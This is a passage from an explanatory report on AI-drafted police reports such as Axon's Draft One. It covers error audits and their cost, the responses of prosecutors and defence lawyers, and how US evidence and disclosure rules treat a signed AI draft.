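If a sample of 300 AI-drafted reports contains no serious errors, the department can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all its AI-drafted reports contain one. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of reports in the sample. If the sample contains one serious error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that auditors find every serious error. If they find only 80% of them, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.2%. The audit also misses errors that the footage can't reveal. The result applies only to the period and types of case in the sample, so a clean audit of lost-property reports doesn't measure errors in arrest reports, and a January result may not hold after a new model is introduced in March.

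Even a 1% rate of serious errors can affect many people. It would mean 30 flawed reports in a set of 3,000, about the number that Palm Beach County found for roughly four months.

Small departments would struggle to get such a precise result. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo, about three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers. Finding no errors in a random sample of 30 reports from a much larger number shows only that the error rate is probably below 9.5%. Twelve departments could each contribute 25 reports to a shared audit of 300, which would test the software across all of them but would not show whether one department's officers were much less careful than the rest.

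### What an audit would cost

No department seems to have published the cost of such an audit, but redacting footage gives a rough guide. Police in Spokane, Washington, spend about 11 minutes of staff time on each minute of raw video, according to a 2023 city study cited by the R Street Institute. If the study's figure of $8.36 is the cost per minute of video, staff time costs about $46 an hour.

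If each of the 300 reports has 30 minutes of relevant footage, the total is 9,000 minutes. An auditor should need much less time than someone blurring faces frame by frame. At two minutes of work per minute of video, the audit would take 300 hours and cost about $13,700. If it were as slow as redaction, it would cost about $75,000.

The lower figure is about 5% of what Draft One alone would have cost Manchester each year, going by the budget share Adams reported. That seems a reasonable price for finding out whether the main safeguard works. The work would still take one employee about seven and a half weeks full-time, which a short-staffed department may not be able to spare. A department could spread the work over a year at 25 reports a month, but it would notice a sudden problem later. It could also examine more arrest reports than lost-property reports, provided it adjusted the overall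 rate for the uneven sampling.

Someone outside the patrol chain of command should probably check the reports for errors, because a sergeant who approved a report has a reason to overlook mistakes in it. The vendor would also be a poor choice, since it has a reason to call an error minor.

### Why counting edits is not enough

When drafts are stored, a computer can compare each one with the signed report and calculate the share of words that changed. This takes much less work than watching footage, and a chief could use the results to rank officers in a morning.

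The ranking would have the same weakness as a minimum number of changes, since it would reward rewording over checking. Edit counts also depend on the software. Axon is building a feature that learns each department's style and formatting preferences to reduce manual edits. If it works, edit counts will fall even if officers check the facts as carefully as before.

It would be more useful for a program to count only edits that change names, numbers or times, who said or did something, or words such as "not". These edits are more likely to be corrections than matters of taste, and a vendor could use them to find where its software tends to go wrong. If officers keep changing "twenty" to "two", for example, the transcription probably needs work.

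But a list of corrections contains only the errors that officers noticed. Suppose a department generates 500 drafts and its officers never change a name, a number or a speaker. The software may have made no mistakes of that kind, or it may have made some that the officers missed. To find out, the chief would have to compare some of the reports with the footage.

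## How prosecutors and defence lawyers have responded

In September 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police they would not accept narratives written with the help of AI. No other American prosecutor's office had publicly announced such a refusal, according to Christina Green's 2025 brief *AI-Generated Police Reports*, published by Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of reform-minded elected prosecutors. Prosecutors elsewhere have settled for labels or warnings, and a few are fairly hopeful about the software.

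### King County's reasons

Daniel Clark, who heads the office's main criminal division, explained the decision in a memo to the county's police chiefs and sheriff. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, obtained the memo and published it in full. Clark acknowledged that police were short-staffed and narratives take a long time to write. He ruled out public chatbots such as ChatGPT because they learn from what users type, which breaks federal rules on criminal justice information. Draft One met those rules, but he expected many officers to approve its drafts with mistakes still in them.

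His example was an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. He wrote that a reviewing officer with so much to read on deadline could easily miss such an error. He did not explain how the absent officer got into the report (the AI might have included a name heard over the radio) or whether the officer who signed it had noticed. Green mentions "cases" in which AI-generated reports referred to absent officers, but her source is GeekWire's coverage of Clark's memo, which describes only one.

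Clark was especially worried that an officer would testify that a report was accurate, a defence lawyer would prove that it wasn't, and the officer would blame the software. Draft One would have discarded its draft, so nothing could confirm that the software was at fault. Clark wrote that an honest officer would have no way to show that the mistake was an oversight and not a lie. Prosecutors might then have to add the officer to a Brady list, a record of officers whose credibility is in doubt, named after a 1963 Supreme Court decision.

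He also objected that Axon did not track how many errors its drafts contained or how many of them officers had fixed.

In reply, Axon's Noah Spitzer-Williams said that Draft One works strictly from the audio transcript, that the company had calibrated the model to minimize speculation, and that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report. He did not answer Clark's argument that officers would miss small errors during that review, and he did not mention the missing drafts. Axon had told customers that discarding drafts would spare prosecutors disclosure problems, but the practice gave this office a reason to refuse the product.

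EFF praised the decision in its response to the memo but doubted Clark's hope that AI would soon be able to write reliable reports. The state's association of sheriffs and police chiefs, WASPC (2024), passed King County's explanation on to its members in October and planned a conference session on AI.

King County's prosecutors restated the refusal in Green's brief in June 2025. They don't appear to have publicly withdrawn or reaffirmed it since, so it is unclear whether the policy was still in force in late 2026. Clark had described it as a decision "for now". His objection about small errors is as strong as it was, but another has weakened because departments can now store Draft One's first drafts. An officer whose department does so could show that the software wrote a false sentence.

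### An officer who blames the software

Clark wanted to protect honest officers, but critics of the police worry more about officers who lie. In KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write*, Matthew Guariglia of EFF said that AI-drafted reports could destroy lawyers' ability to cross-examine officers, because an officer caught in a lie on the stand could always answer, "Well, the AI wrote that."

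A stored first draft helps with both problems. If a false sentence in the final report also appears in the draft, the officer probably missed it, unless they typed in the false detail before requesting the draft. If the sentence isn't in the draft, the officer added it later.

Captain Ian White of the Campbell, California, police told KQED that body camera video, which he called the "gold standard" of evidence, should make any error easy to resolve. The video can often show what happened, but not whether the officer or the AI wrote a particular sentence in the report, and it helps the accused only if somebody watches it in time.

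Missed errors may also affect prosecutors in an officer's future cases. Green warns that an office that learns of an inaccuracy may have to disclose it in those cases, even if the officer made an honest mistake. If the officer testifies in 50 cases a year, prosecutors could have to disclose a single careless sign-off in all of them.

She also describes how small errors in a draft could change a judge's ruling on whether a search was legal. If an officer lawfully stops a car and sees drugs on top of the glove compartment, but the draft places them inside it, a judge might throw out good evidence. If a passenger urges the car's owner to allow a search, and the draft attributes the passenger's words to the owner, a judge might uphold a search that the owner had refused.

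### Prosecutors do not choose the software

A prosecutor's office can refuse AI-drafted reports, but the police decide which tools to buy and when to use them. Enforcing a refusal also depends on officers admitting that they used AI. In the blind experiment, police supervisors with decades of experience could not tell which reports involved AI, and prosecutors are unlikely to do better.

Seattle's police watchdog received a complaint in August 2024 that a sergeant was using ChatGPT, Grammarly and other tools to help write internal reports. According to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025), the sergeant admitted using AI but denied entering sensitive information. The department had cautioned officers about unsecured tools but had no AI policy of its own. An officer could just as easily paste a chatbot's paragraph into an incident report.

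Refusing an AI-assisted report also causes problems when the case is serious. If the report describes a stabbing, the prosecutor is unlikely to drop the case and will probably ask the officer to write a new account. By then the officer has read the AI draft, so the new account may repeat its mistakes without an AI label.

Hennepin County, Minnesota, shows how hard it can be for prosecutors to set the rules. Mary Moriarty, the Hennepin County Attorney, said in Green's brief that police had assured her office they would not use AI to generate reports. But MPR News' *Here's how one Twin Cities police department is using AI* reported in October 2025 that officers in Bloomington and Brooklyn Park, both in the county, were trying out Draft One. Both accounts may be true. County attorneys in Minnesota prosecute felonies and city attorneys handle most lesser offences, so the departments could have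 kept the software out of cases bound for Moriarty's office.

In neighboring Dakota County, the county attorney was not accepting AI-drafted reports, but the city attorney in Eagan apparently was. An Eagan officer could therefore use Draft One for a car break-in but not for a felony assault. Lieutenant Nate Tennyson told MPR News that the department was close to an agreement with the county. He said another reason to keep to smaller cases was that Draft One could write no more than 850 words at the time.

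Tennyson also argued that police reports are "really just notes, they're not evidentiary", because the evidence is what officers say in court. That fairly describes a case that goes to trial, but prosecutors decide on charges long before any officer testifies.

Prosecutors in San Mateo County, California, were more hopeful, and Assistant District Attorney Rebecca Baum told KQED in 2024 that her office was cautiously optimistic. Her main concerns were that audio doesn't capture injuries, intoxication or a witness's manner, and that officers might leave out facts suggesting innocence, which prosecutors must disclose. KQED also watched an officer in the county review a draft about a domestic incident involving Spanish speakers. Draft One, which then understood only English, had confused who was speaking and who was related to whom. The officer called such mistakes "easy to correct", which was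 probably true for her because she speaks Spanish and had just conducted the interviews.

The prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, was more wary. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) found that a small but growing number of departments in the state were using the tools, and that the prosecutor had warned them to "be cautious".

National guidance largely leaves the choice to each office. The National Best Practices Committee's *Integrating AI* (2025), written for prosecutors by a committee with members in 30 states, tells offices to find out which AI tools local police use and to assess how they affect their cases and the admissibility of evidence. Green advises prosecutors to monitor police use of the tools and then either decline the reports or set safeguards. She adds that if software makes reports quicker to write, police could send prosecutors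 more minor cases than they can handle.

### Two hearings in Phoenix

A deputy county attorney in Maricopa County, Arizona, wrote the national committee's guide with two other people. In November 2026, his office had to improvise after a judicial officer in the county declined to rely on an AI-assisted report.

A state trooper arrested a man on October 29 for driving at over 100 miles an hour on an interstate in Phoenix. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper reported the smell of alcohol, several open containers and all six signs of intoxication on field sobriety tests. The trooper's report ended with a notice that Truleo's AI had helped generate it.

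According to Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, the notice also claimed that the facts came solely from the officer's account. But Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner at the first hearing, said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, and so could not determine probable cause. He released the man but left prosecutors free to pursue the case. Henderson reports that the man did not appear for his next court date.

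The trooper's department has stricter rules than most. A lawyer for the department told ABC News that troopers must check each draft against body camera footage and other evidence before submitting it, and that a supervisor must then review the report. The trooper may have done all of this, but the label did not mention footage, so Fenzel had no way to know.

His decision could also discourage honesty. If the trooper had left out the label, the same allegations would very likely have been enough for probable cause, so a police chief could conclude that it is safest to disclose as little as state law allows.

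The county attorney's office responded by suggesting different wording. Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that the television station ABC15 had obtained the office's email to police agencies. In the email, dated November 10, the office admitted that prosecutors did not yet know what judges expected, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). In the proposed disclosure, the officer states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and formatting, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

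An officer could honestly sign the template after typing a narrative and having software correct the grammar, but probably not after using Draft One, which does much more than tidy the officer's prose. In the apartment case, the software produced "twenty minutes", but the officer's investigation had found "two". The template might reassure a judge while giving a false account of how the report was written.

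The second case came from Gilbert, a Phoenix suburb, where police arrested a woman on November 12 after a family dispute involving a knife. The report included Draft One's standard acknowledgement. Fenzel found no probable cause for the felony assault charge, mainly because the narrative recorded no specific threats and no movement toward the alleged victim. He did find probable cause for two misdemeanors, but noted that the evidence had limited weight because he knew so little about how much AI had contributed. The Phoenix Focal presents the two decisions together as a response to AI, but the second suggests that the commissioner will accept an AI-assisted report for some purposes.

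### What defence lawyers ask for

The published accounts of the Phoenix hearings don't credit a defence lawyer with raising the issue. Defence lawyers have been advised to do much more than they are reported to have done, and there seems to be no reported case in which a lawyer used a stored first draft to expose an error that an officer had missed.

The most detailed guidance is by Resch, in *Generative Suspicion*, an article in Criminal Legal News that draws on Ferguson's law review article of the same name. Resch tells lawyers to treat every fact in an AI-assisted narrative as unreliable until they have traced it to its source. They should ask for:

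- every draft, including ones the officer rejected
- the prompts, and the incident type and severity that the officer selected
- the department's settings, and whether the officer met any required number of edits
- access logs and edit histories with times and user names
- the vendor's contract, the department's AI policy and any tests of accuracy

He advises lawyers to seek an order preserving these records at the start of a case. If some are missing, lawyers can ask the judge to exclude the report or to tell the jury that it may count their absence against the prosecution. Whether the judge agrees depends on the state's rules and on why the records are missing.

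Much of the list is unrealistic for an ordinary case. A lawyer is unlikely to extract a vendor's training data for a shoplifting charge, and some departments never kept their drafts. The most useful items are probably the recording, its transcript, the first draft and the signed report. With those, a lawyer could find "twenty minutes" in the apartment report, hear the man say "two" on the recording and show that the officer left the error in place.

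At a hearing or trial, the lawyer can then question the officer about the review. Resch relays questions from Ferguson, including what the officer consulted while reading the draft, how long they spent comparing it with the footage and what discrepancies they found. An officer who can't remember any of this will look careless, but even a conscientious officer might not remember how they reviewed a routine report ten months earlier.

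Questions about particular words may be more productive. In the apartment draft, the brother "admitted" to grabbing his sister, though he had only said "Yeah, okay." A lawyer could ask whether the officer or the software chose that word. If it was the software, the lawyer can play the recording and ask whether the officer would have chosen the same word. If the officer says yes, the jury can compare the word with the recording. If not, the lawyer can ask why the officer signed a report containing it, and what else in the report the officer would not have written.

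### Whether the other side will catch it

Vendors and police can reasonably argue that sign-off is only one of several checks, since a defence lawyer has a strong incentive to find errors that hurt the client. The accused can also help find them. The brother in the apartment knows that he said "two minutes" and that his sister made the threat. A sergeant or prosecutor was not there, and the officer lacks the brother's strong reason to object.

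A defence lawyer can test an account of events only with the footage and the time to watch it. A 1973 national standard, which defender offices still cite, allows one lawyer up to 400 misdemeanors a year, or 5.2 hours per case in a 2,080-hour working year. A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND and several legal bodies recommended 13.8 hours for even the least serious misdemeanors. If each of the 400 cases had 45 minutes of footage from each of two officers, watching it all once would take 600 hours, or 15 full working weeks.

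The footage may also arrive late. Some states require prosecutors to hand over most of their evidence early, while others let them wait until closer to trial. Even prosecutors willing to share footage early may first have to get it from the police and redact it. By then, the defendant may have pleaded guilty. The Supreme Court noted in 2012 that 94% of state convictions came from guilty pleas.

The effect can be estimated with invented numbers. In an earlier example, officers caught 60% of the consequential errors in a department's drafts and signed 80 reports that still contained one. Suppose all 80 lead to charges. The defence lawyer gets the footage before the plea in half of these cases, watches the relevant part in 40% of those, and notices the error 70% of the time. The number of errors the defence finds is

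$$80 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 \approx 11$$

The other 69 would remain. If prosecutors sent the footage in every case before making an offer, lawyers would find about 22. If a link to the right passage also made lawyers twice as likely to watch it, they would find about 45. The real percentages are unknown and surely vary widely between counties, but the weakest step limits how much this kind of check can catch.

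Defence lawyers also have no reason to point out errors that favour their clients. If a draft omits a victim's injuries, the prosecutor would have to notice the omission, and prosecutors have heavy caseloads of their own.

Restricting AI drafting to minor offences is therefore less protective than it seems. An error in a minor case is likely to do less harm than one in a felony case, but if the officer misses it, it is also least likely to be found, because lawyers have the most time and the most reason to watch the footage in felony cases.

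### One misdemeanor, from report to plea

Suppose the officer in the apartment case relies on memory to correct the false sentence about handcuffs but misses the other errors. The officer made no arrest that night. Two weeks later, a city prosecutor charges the brother with misdemeanor assault and making a threat.

| Point in the case | What that person relies on | Does anyone watch the recording? |
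|---|---|---|
| The officer signs the report | The draft and memory | No. The shift is nearly over. |
| The sergeant approves it | The signed narrative | No. The account is clear and consistent. |
| The prosecutor files charges | The narrative | No. The footage is available, but 30 other files are waiting. |
| A judge issues a summons | A complaint based on the narrative | No. The court does not have the footage. |
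| The defence lawyer meets the brother | The narrative and his account | No. She has requested the footage, but it has not arrived. |
| The prosecutor offers a deal | The narrative | No. Nobody has disputed it yet. |
| A judge accepts the plea | The prosecutor's summary of the narrative | No. Both sides have agreed. |

At their first meeting, in a courthouse corridor, the brother tells his lawyer that he had only just arrived and that his sister threatened him. The lawyer thinks he may well be right, but she can't prove it without the footage, which will take about three weeks to arrive. The prosecutor is offering a fine and no jail if he pleads guilty to disorderly conduct today. If he refuses, he will lose another day's pay to come back to court, and he could be convicted of assault.

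The defendant takes the plea offer. The judge asks what facts support the plea, and the prosecutor reads from the report that the defendant had been in the apartment for twenty minutes. Anyone who had played a few seconds of the audio before then would have known this was wrong. After the plea, nobody has a reason to play it, and the department can delete the recording when its retention period ends.

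## What the signature does under the rules of evidence

The brother in the apartment case pleaded guilty before any judge had to decide whether the police report was admissible. That is normal, because the Federal Rules of Evidence mainly govern trials. Rule 1101 exempts grand juries, warrant applications, preliminary hearings, bail and sentencing from almost all of these rules. The federal rules apply only in federal courts, but state courts hear most criminal cases, and most states have similar rules.

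### Decisions made before trial

Judges generally have to review a warrantless arrest within 48 hours, often on the report alone. A prosecutor can get a grand jury indictment by calling one officer to summarize what other officers reported. Months later, a judge may use the report's narrative to decide a sentence. Ferguson expects AI drafts to affect misdemeanors and low-level felonies most, because police do little investigation in these cases and grand juries play only a small part in them.

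The Fourth Amendment allows search warrants only on probable cause "supported by Oath or affirmation", so an officer swears to an affidavit, which may contain paragraphs copied from the report. The judge decides whether there is a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, usually without hearing from anyone who disagrees.

The defence can challenge a search at a suppression hearing, where it asks a judge to exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully. Under Rule 104(a), the judge "is not bound by evidence rules, except those on privilege", so the judge can consider a report that a jury would never see.

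If police searched without a warrant, the prosecution normally has to justify the search based on what the officer knew at the time. Courts excuse some reasonable mistakes made at the scene, but a drafting error happens afterward, so it can't have been one of the officer's reasons for searching. If police had a warrant, the defendant has to challenge the warrant, and a false sentence in the affidavit may have been the judge's reason for issuing it.

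### Whether signing an unread draft is reckless

*Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, sets the test for false statements in a warrant affidavit. To get a hearing, the defendant must make a "substantial preliminary showing" that the officer included a false statement "knowingly and intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the truth". Negligence and innocent mistakes are not enough. The statement must also have been necessary to the finding of probable cause. If the defendant proves the intent or recklessness at the hearing, the judge sets the false statement aside and excludes what police found under the warrant if the rest of the affidavit would not have justified it.

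The Supreme Court did not define recklessness in *Franks*. Many lower courts borrow a test from defamation law, under which an officer is reckless if they seriously doubted the statement or had obvious reasons to doubt it. Failing to check the statement is not reckless in itself. An officer who skims a fluent draft and notices nothing wrong has no doubts, so more fluent drafts could make a *Franks* challenge harder to win.

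An officer who swears to a draft without reading it is in a worse position, because anyone who swears to an affidavit claims to know what it contains, and this officer knows that claim is untrue. A judge could reasonably call that reckless, but there seems to be no reported American decision on an unread AI draft. Warnings could also count against an officer. If a department has told its officers that the software often confuses speakers, an officer who swears to a disputed threat without replaying the recording had an obvious reason to doubt who made the threat.

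*Franks* also concerns only the state of mind of the officer who swears to the affidavit. A lie by a private informant doesn't invalidate a warrant if the officer honestly believed it. Courts might treat the software the same way, and then a detail it invented would not help the defendant if the officer passed it on in good faith.

A lawyer could also challenge how the officer claims to know something. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* proposes this for affidavits based on AI-enhanced video, where judges can examine whether the officer accurately described the source of their knowledge. The same argument could apply to an AI-drafted affidavit that says "I observed". If the detail came from a transcript and the officer never saw it, those words are false even if the detail is true.

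A department's own conduct may matter too. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), police arrested a man because a neighboring county had failed to remove a withdrawn warrant from its database. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence they found on him, treating the failure as isolated negligence, but it left room for a different result where negligence is "recurring or systemic". A defence lawyer could argue that a department meets that description if its audits found many uncorrected errors and it did nothing about them.

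### Perjury and errors the signer never noticed

Federal perjury law applies to a person under oath who "willfully" states something material "which he does not believe to be true". An officer who believes "twenty minutes" is correct when signing the draft has not committed perjury, however carelessly they read it. Laws on false police reports also often require the officer to know the statement is false. In California, an officer commits a crime by filing a report with a material statement they know to be false, even if nobody required them to certify it.

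California also has a stricter-sounding provision, section 125 of its Penal Code, which treats an "unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a knowing lie. This could be a problem for an officer who swears to facts in a draft they never read. But perjury in California still requires an intent to state something false, and an honest but mistaken belief is a defence.

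It may be easier to prove that an officer lied about reviewing a report than about the facts in it. Under Axon's default acknowledgement, officers state that they have "reviewed the report in detail". An officer who never opened the report knows this is false, even if every fact in the narrative is right. Axon's wording is not an oath, so a false acknowledgement would not ordinarily be perjury. If a department put the same words above a declaration under penalty of perjury, a prosecutor could charge the officer with perjury, but would have to prove that the claim about the review was material and that the officer had not read the report.

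### How a draft becomes the officer's statement

At trial, the signature matters because of adoption, in which a person makes someone else's text their own statement. Long before AI, witnesses did this by signing statements that detectives had typed. The Supreme Court has held that an interviewer's notes can count as the witness's statement if the interviewer read them back and the witness approved them. The witness did not have to compare the notes with a recording.

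Whether an officer has adopted the text depends on whether they accepted it, not on how they checked it. An officer who reads "twenty minutes" in the draft and moves on has adopted that statement as fully as one who replayed the audio. A lawyer could argue that an officer who never read the report didn't adopt it, but the signed acknowledgement is evidence that the officer did read it, and usually only the officer can contradict that.

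An unsigned AI draft probably falls outside the hearsay rule, because Rule 801 defines a statement as "a person's" assertion and a language model is not a person. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) also considers the rule probably inapplicable to acknowledged AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Once the officer signs, the draft becomes a person's out-of-court statement, and the hearsay rule applies to it.

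### The trial rules one by one

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Rule 802 bars it unless an exception applies. The exception for public records, Rule 803(8), does not cover "a matter observed by law-enforcement personnel" in a criminal case, so the prosecution normally can't use the report to prove what the officer saw and has to call the officer to testify. The defence has more freedom, because the same rule admits findings from an official investigation when a party offers them "against the government".

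The exclusion for police observations does not apply in civil cases, such as a lawsuit over an officer's use of force. In those cases, a court can admit a report unless the opposing side shows that its source or other circumstances "indicate a lack of trustworthiness". How well the officer reviewed the report could directly affect whether it is admitted, since a lawyer could cite a signature made seconds after the draft appeared as a reason not to trust it.

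Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, is the hearsay exception that depends most directly on adoption. It applies when an officer once knew about something but "now cannot recall well enough to testify fully and accurately". A lawyer may read the record to the jury if the witness "made or adopted" it when the matter was fresh in their memory and it "accurately reflects the witness's knowledge". Courts often accept testimony that the witness would not have signed an inaccurate record, even if the witness no longer remembers the events. The lawyer must show that the conditions are more likely than not met. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee recommended publishing an amendment to Rule 104(a) that would add this existing standard to the rule's text.

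A recorded recollection must be about something the witness once knew, so details the officer never perceived don't qualify. If Sergeant Gilmore never noticed the color of the suspects' car, signing a report that states the color can't make it his recorded recollection.

Rule 612 covers an officer who rereads the report and then testifies from memory. A lawyer can use almost any document to refresh a witness's memory, whoever wrote it and however inaccurate it is. The opposing lawyer may then inspect the document, question the witness about it and introduce the relevant parts. If the officer read it before taking the stand, the opposing lawyer may do this only if the judge decides that "justice requires" it. The rule depends on a distinction between reviving a memory and supplying one, but the research on misinformation suggests that the officer may be unable to tell the difference.

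Rule 613 covers the use of a witness's earlier statement to challenge their testimony. Since December 2024, a lawyer who wants to prove an inconsistent statement with outside evidence must normally first give the witness a chance to explain or deny it, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*. An officer could then say that the software wrote the sentence.

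The rule on how juries may use such a statement has just changed. Under Rule 801(d)(1)(A), an inconsistent statement used to count as proof of the facts only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury in a trial, hearing or similar proceeding. Otherwise, the jury could use it only to judge the witness's credibility. In April, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ordered an amendment that removes this requirement, effective December 1, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that parties can now offer any inconsistent statement by a testifying witness as proof of the facts.

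The change gives an ordinary signature on a police report more legal effect. If an officer's testimony differs from the report, either side can ask the jury to believe the report. Rule 803(8), a hearsay exception, doesn't prevent this because the amended rule no longer defines the statement as hearsay. If an officer signs an AI draft that contains an error and later testifies accurately, the error could therefore be used as evidence of guilt.

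According to a draft committee note that the American Association for Justice (2024) circulated, the reason for the amendment is that the witness is in court, so lawyers can question them under oath about both the earlier statement and the events. That works well for an officer who wrote the sentence in question. If the AI wrote it and the officer overlooked it, lawyers can still ask the officer what happened, but the officer may know nothing about why the report contains those words.

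A court can also admit a report that agrees with the officer's testimony. Rule 801(d)(1)(B) allows an earlier consistent statement if the opposing lawyer has suggested that the witness recently invented their account, or has attacked the witness's credibility on another ground. A defence lawyer who attacks an officer's memory may therefore give the prosecutor a reason to offer the report. The jury may then see the report as independent support for the testimony, even though the officer read it to refresh their memory.

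Authentication under Rule 901 is easier to satisfy. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence to support a finding that it "is what the proponent claims it is". An officer who testifies "this is the report I signed" has provided that evidence, even if the report is full of mistakes. Rule 901(b)(9), which offers one way to authenticate a machine's output, does refer to whether a process "produces an accurate result", but a prosecutor offering a signed report would not need to use it. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability.

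### Cross-examining an officer on a model's words

The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to question the witnesses against them. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use an absent witness's testimonial statement unless that witness is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. A police report written to help prosecute a past crime is usually testimonial.

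If the signing officer testifies, the Confrontation Clause is probably satisfied even if the officer can explain very little. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a prison counselor with a severe head injury remembered naming his attacker in the hospital but could not remember seeing who attacked him. The Supreme Court held that the defendant's opportunity to question him was enough, since the defense could point out his memory loss to the jury. An officer who answers "I don't know why it uses that word, but I signed it" is likely to satisfy the same test.

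The defendant still loses something, because an officer can explain why they kept a word such as "admitted" but not why the model chose it. The Confrontation Clause probably doesn't entitle the defendant to call an engineer from Axon, because courts have generally not treated a machine's output as the statement of a human witness. An engineer probably wouldn't know why the model chose that word either.

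The constitutional objection is stronger when a report combines footage from several officers, as Draft One allows. A colleague who described an injury on the recording is a human witness, and the signing officer can't testify to what the colleague saw. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert could not present an absent analyst's testimonial findings to the jury as the basis for the expert's own opinion. The Advisory Committee notes that lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such findings without revealing them. An officer who isn't testifying as an expert has even less justification for presenting a colleague's observations as their own.

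### What prosecutors must hand over

The defence can use these materials only if it receives them. Several federal disclosure duties could cover a draft, and they apply at different points in a case.

| Source of the duty | What prosecutors must disclose | When | Whether it covers an AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) | Evidence that favors the accused and could affect the outcome | Early enough for the defence to use it | Yes, if the draft contains something helpful that the signed report lacks |
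| *Giglio v. United States* (1972) | Evidence that could damage a prosecution witness's credibility | As for *Brady*, but the Constitution does not require it before a guilty plea | Possibly, if it shows that the officer signed a false statement |
| Jencks Act (1957) | A witness's own earlier statements on the subject of their testimony | After the witness has testified for the prosecution | Probably not until the officer signs or approves it |

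Under *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose evidence that could damage a witness's credibility before a defendant pleads guilty. Because most defendants plead guilty, many would never receive an AI draft that mattered only because it showed the officer's review was careless. State disclosure rules are sometimes broader.

*Brady* covers evidence that police have, even if the prosecutor has never seen it, so a prosecutor who doesn't ask whether drafts exist can still violate the rule. Other records may also count. Resch notes that Axon's quality survey lets officers report "False Statements" and "Incorrect Timelines" in drafts. If an officer selected one of those answers and then signed the report without fixing the problem, the survey response could be more damaging than the draft.

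The Jencks Act also depends on adoption, since it covers a written statement that the witness "signed or otherwise adopted or approved". It probably doesn't cover an unsigned preview that the officer discards. But officers who have to sign Axon's acknowledgement before they revise the text have arguably approved the unrevised draft, which would make it their statement under the Act and let the defence use it to challenge their testimony. California's SB 524 avoids this for drafts that do not become the official report, but a state law doesn't control the meaning of a federal one.

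The Act also covers a recording or transcript that is a "substantially verbatim" account of what the witness said. An officer who describes the scene aloud for the camera is therefore probably creating a Jencks statement, whether or not the draft counts as one.

If a department has discarded a draft, the defendant usually has a weak constitutional claim. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), losing evidence that might have helped the accused violates due process only if police acted in bad faith. A lawyer could cite Axon's wish to avoid "disclosure headaches" to show bad faith, but that is evidence of the vendor's motive, and courts usually look at whether police knew the particular evidence might help the defendant. An officer who discarded a draft by closing a browser window in 2024 probably didn't consider whether it might.

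### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee has spent three years studying whether AI needs its own evidence rule. Its main proposal, Rule 707, would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The committee wants to stop parties from avoiding those standards by having a witness who merely "pressed the button" introduce the output.

The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The ACLU and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. A few others thought there was no problem to solve yet. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence", added a notice requirement and required an expert in all but exceptional circumstances. But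 it did not recommend adopting the rule or publishing the new version for comment.

In June, the Standing Committee, which oversees the rulemaking, sent proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 back for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A symposium scheduled for October 2026 will consider whether the rule is needed (Lawyers for Civil Justice, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible date for Rule 707 more than three years away.

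Even if the judiciary adopted the rule, it would probably not reach most signed police reports. The revised text covers AI evidence at trial that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness", meaning analysis that requires an expert. An officer's description of a man reaching for his pocket is ordinary eyewitness testimony. Resch suggests challenging AI-drafted text under the standards for expert evidence, but a prosecutor could again reply that the report is eyewitness testimony. The prosecutor would also argue that the signature had made the text the officer's statement.

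Rule 707 might apply if the software contributed something that the officer could not. For example, a video model might indicate, based on a few blurred frames, that a hand had entered a pocket. The committee's draft note would direct judges to consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted" and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. These considerations are useful for AI-drafted reports too, but the rule would seldom require judges to apply them to such reports.

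### Ferguson's argument and the boilerplate reply

In *Generative Suspicion*, Ferguson argues that reasonable suspicion and probable cause have always depended on officers explaining what they saw. Both standards require facts, and for more than a century a human officer has supplied them in a narrative. Ferguson fears that software will replace those facts with "AI-generative suspicion", in which a model fills gaps in the officer's knowledge with what usually appears in police reports.

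He contrasts two views of the police report. On the narrow view, it exists to move a case along, so an accurate draft serves that purpose whoever wrote it. On the broader view, it also holds officers accountable by making them justify their use of power. An accurate draft could still fail to do that if the software supplied the justification.

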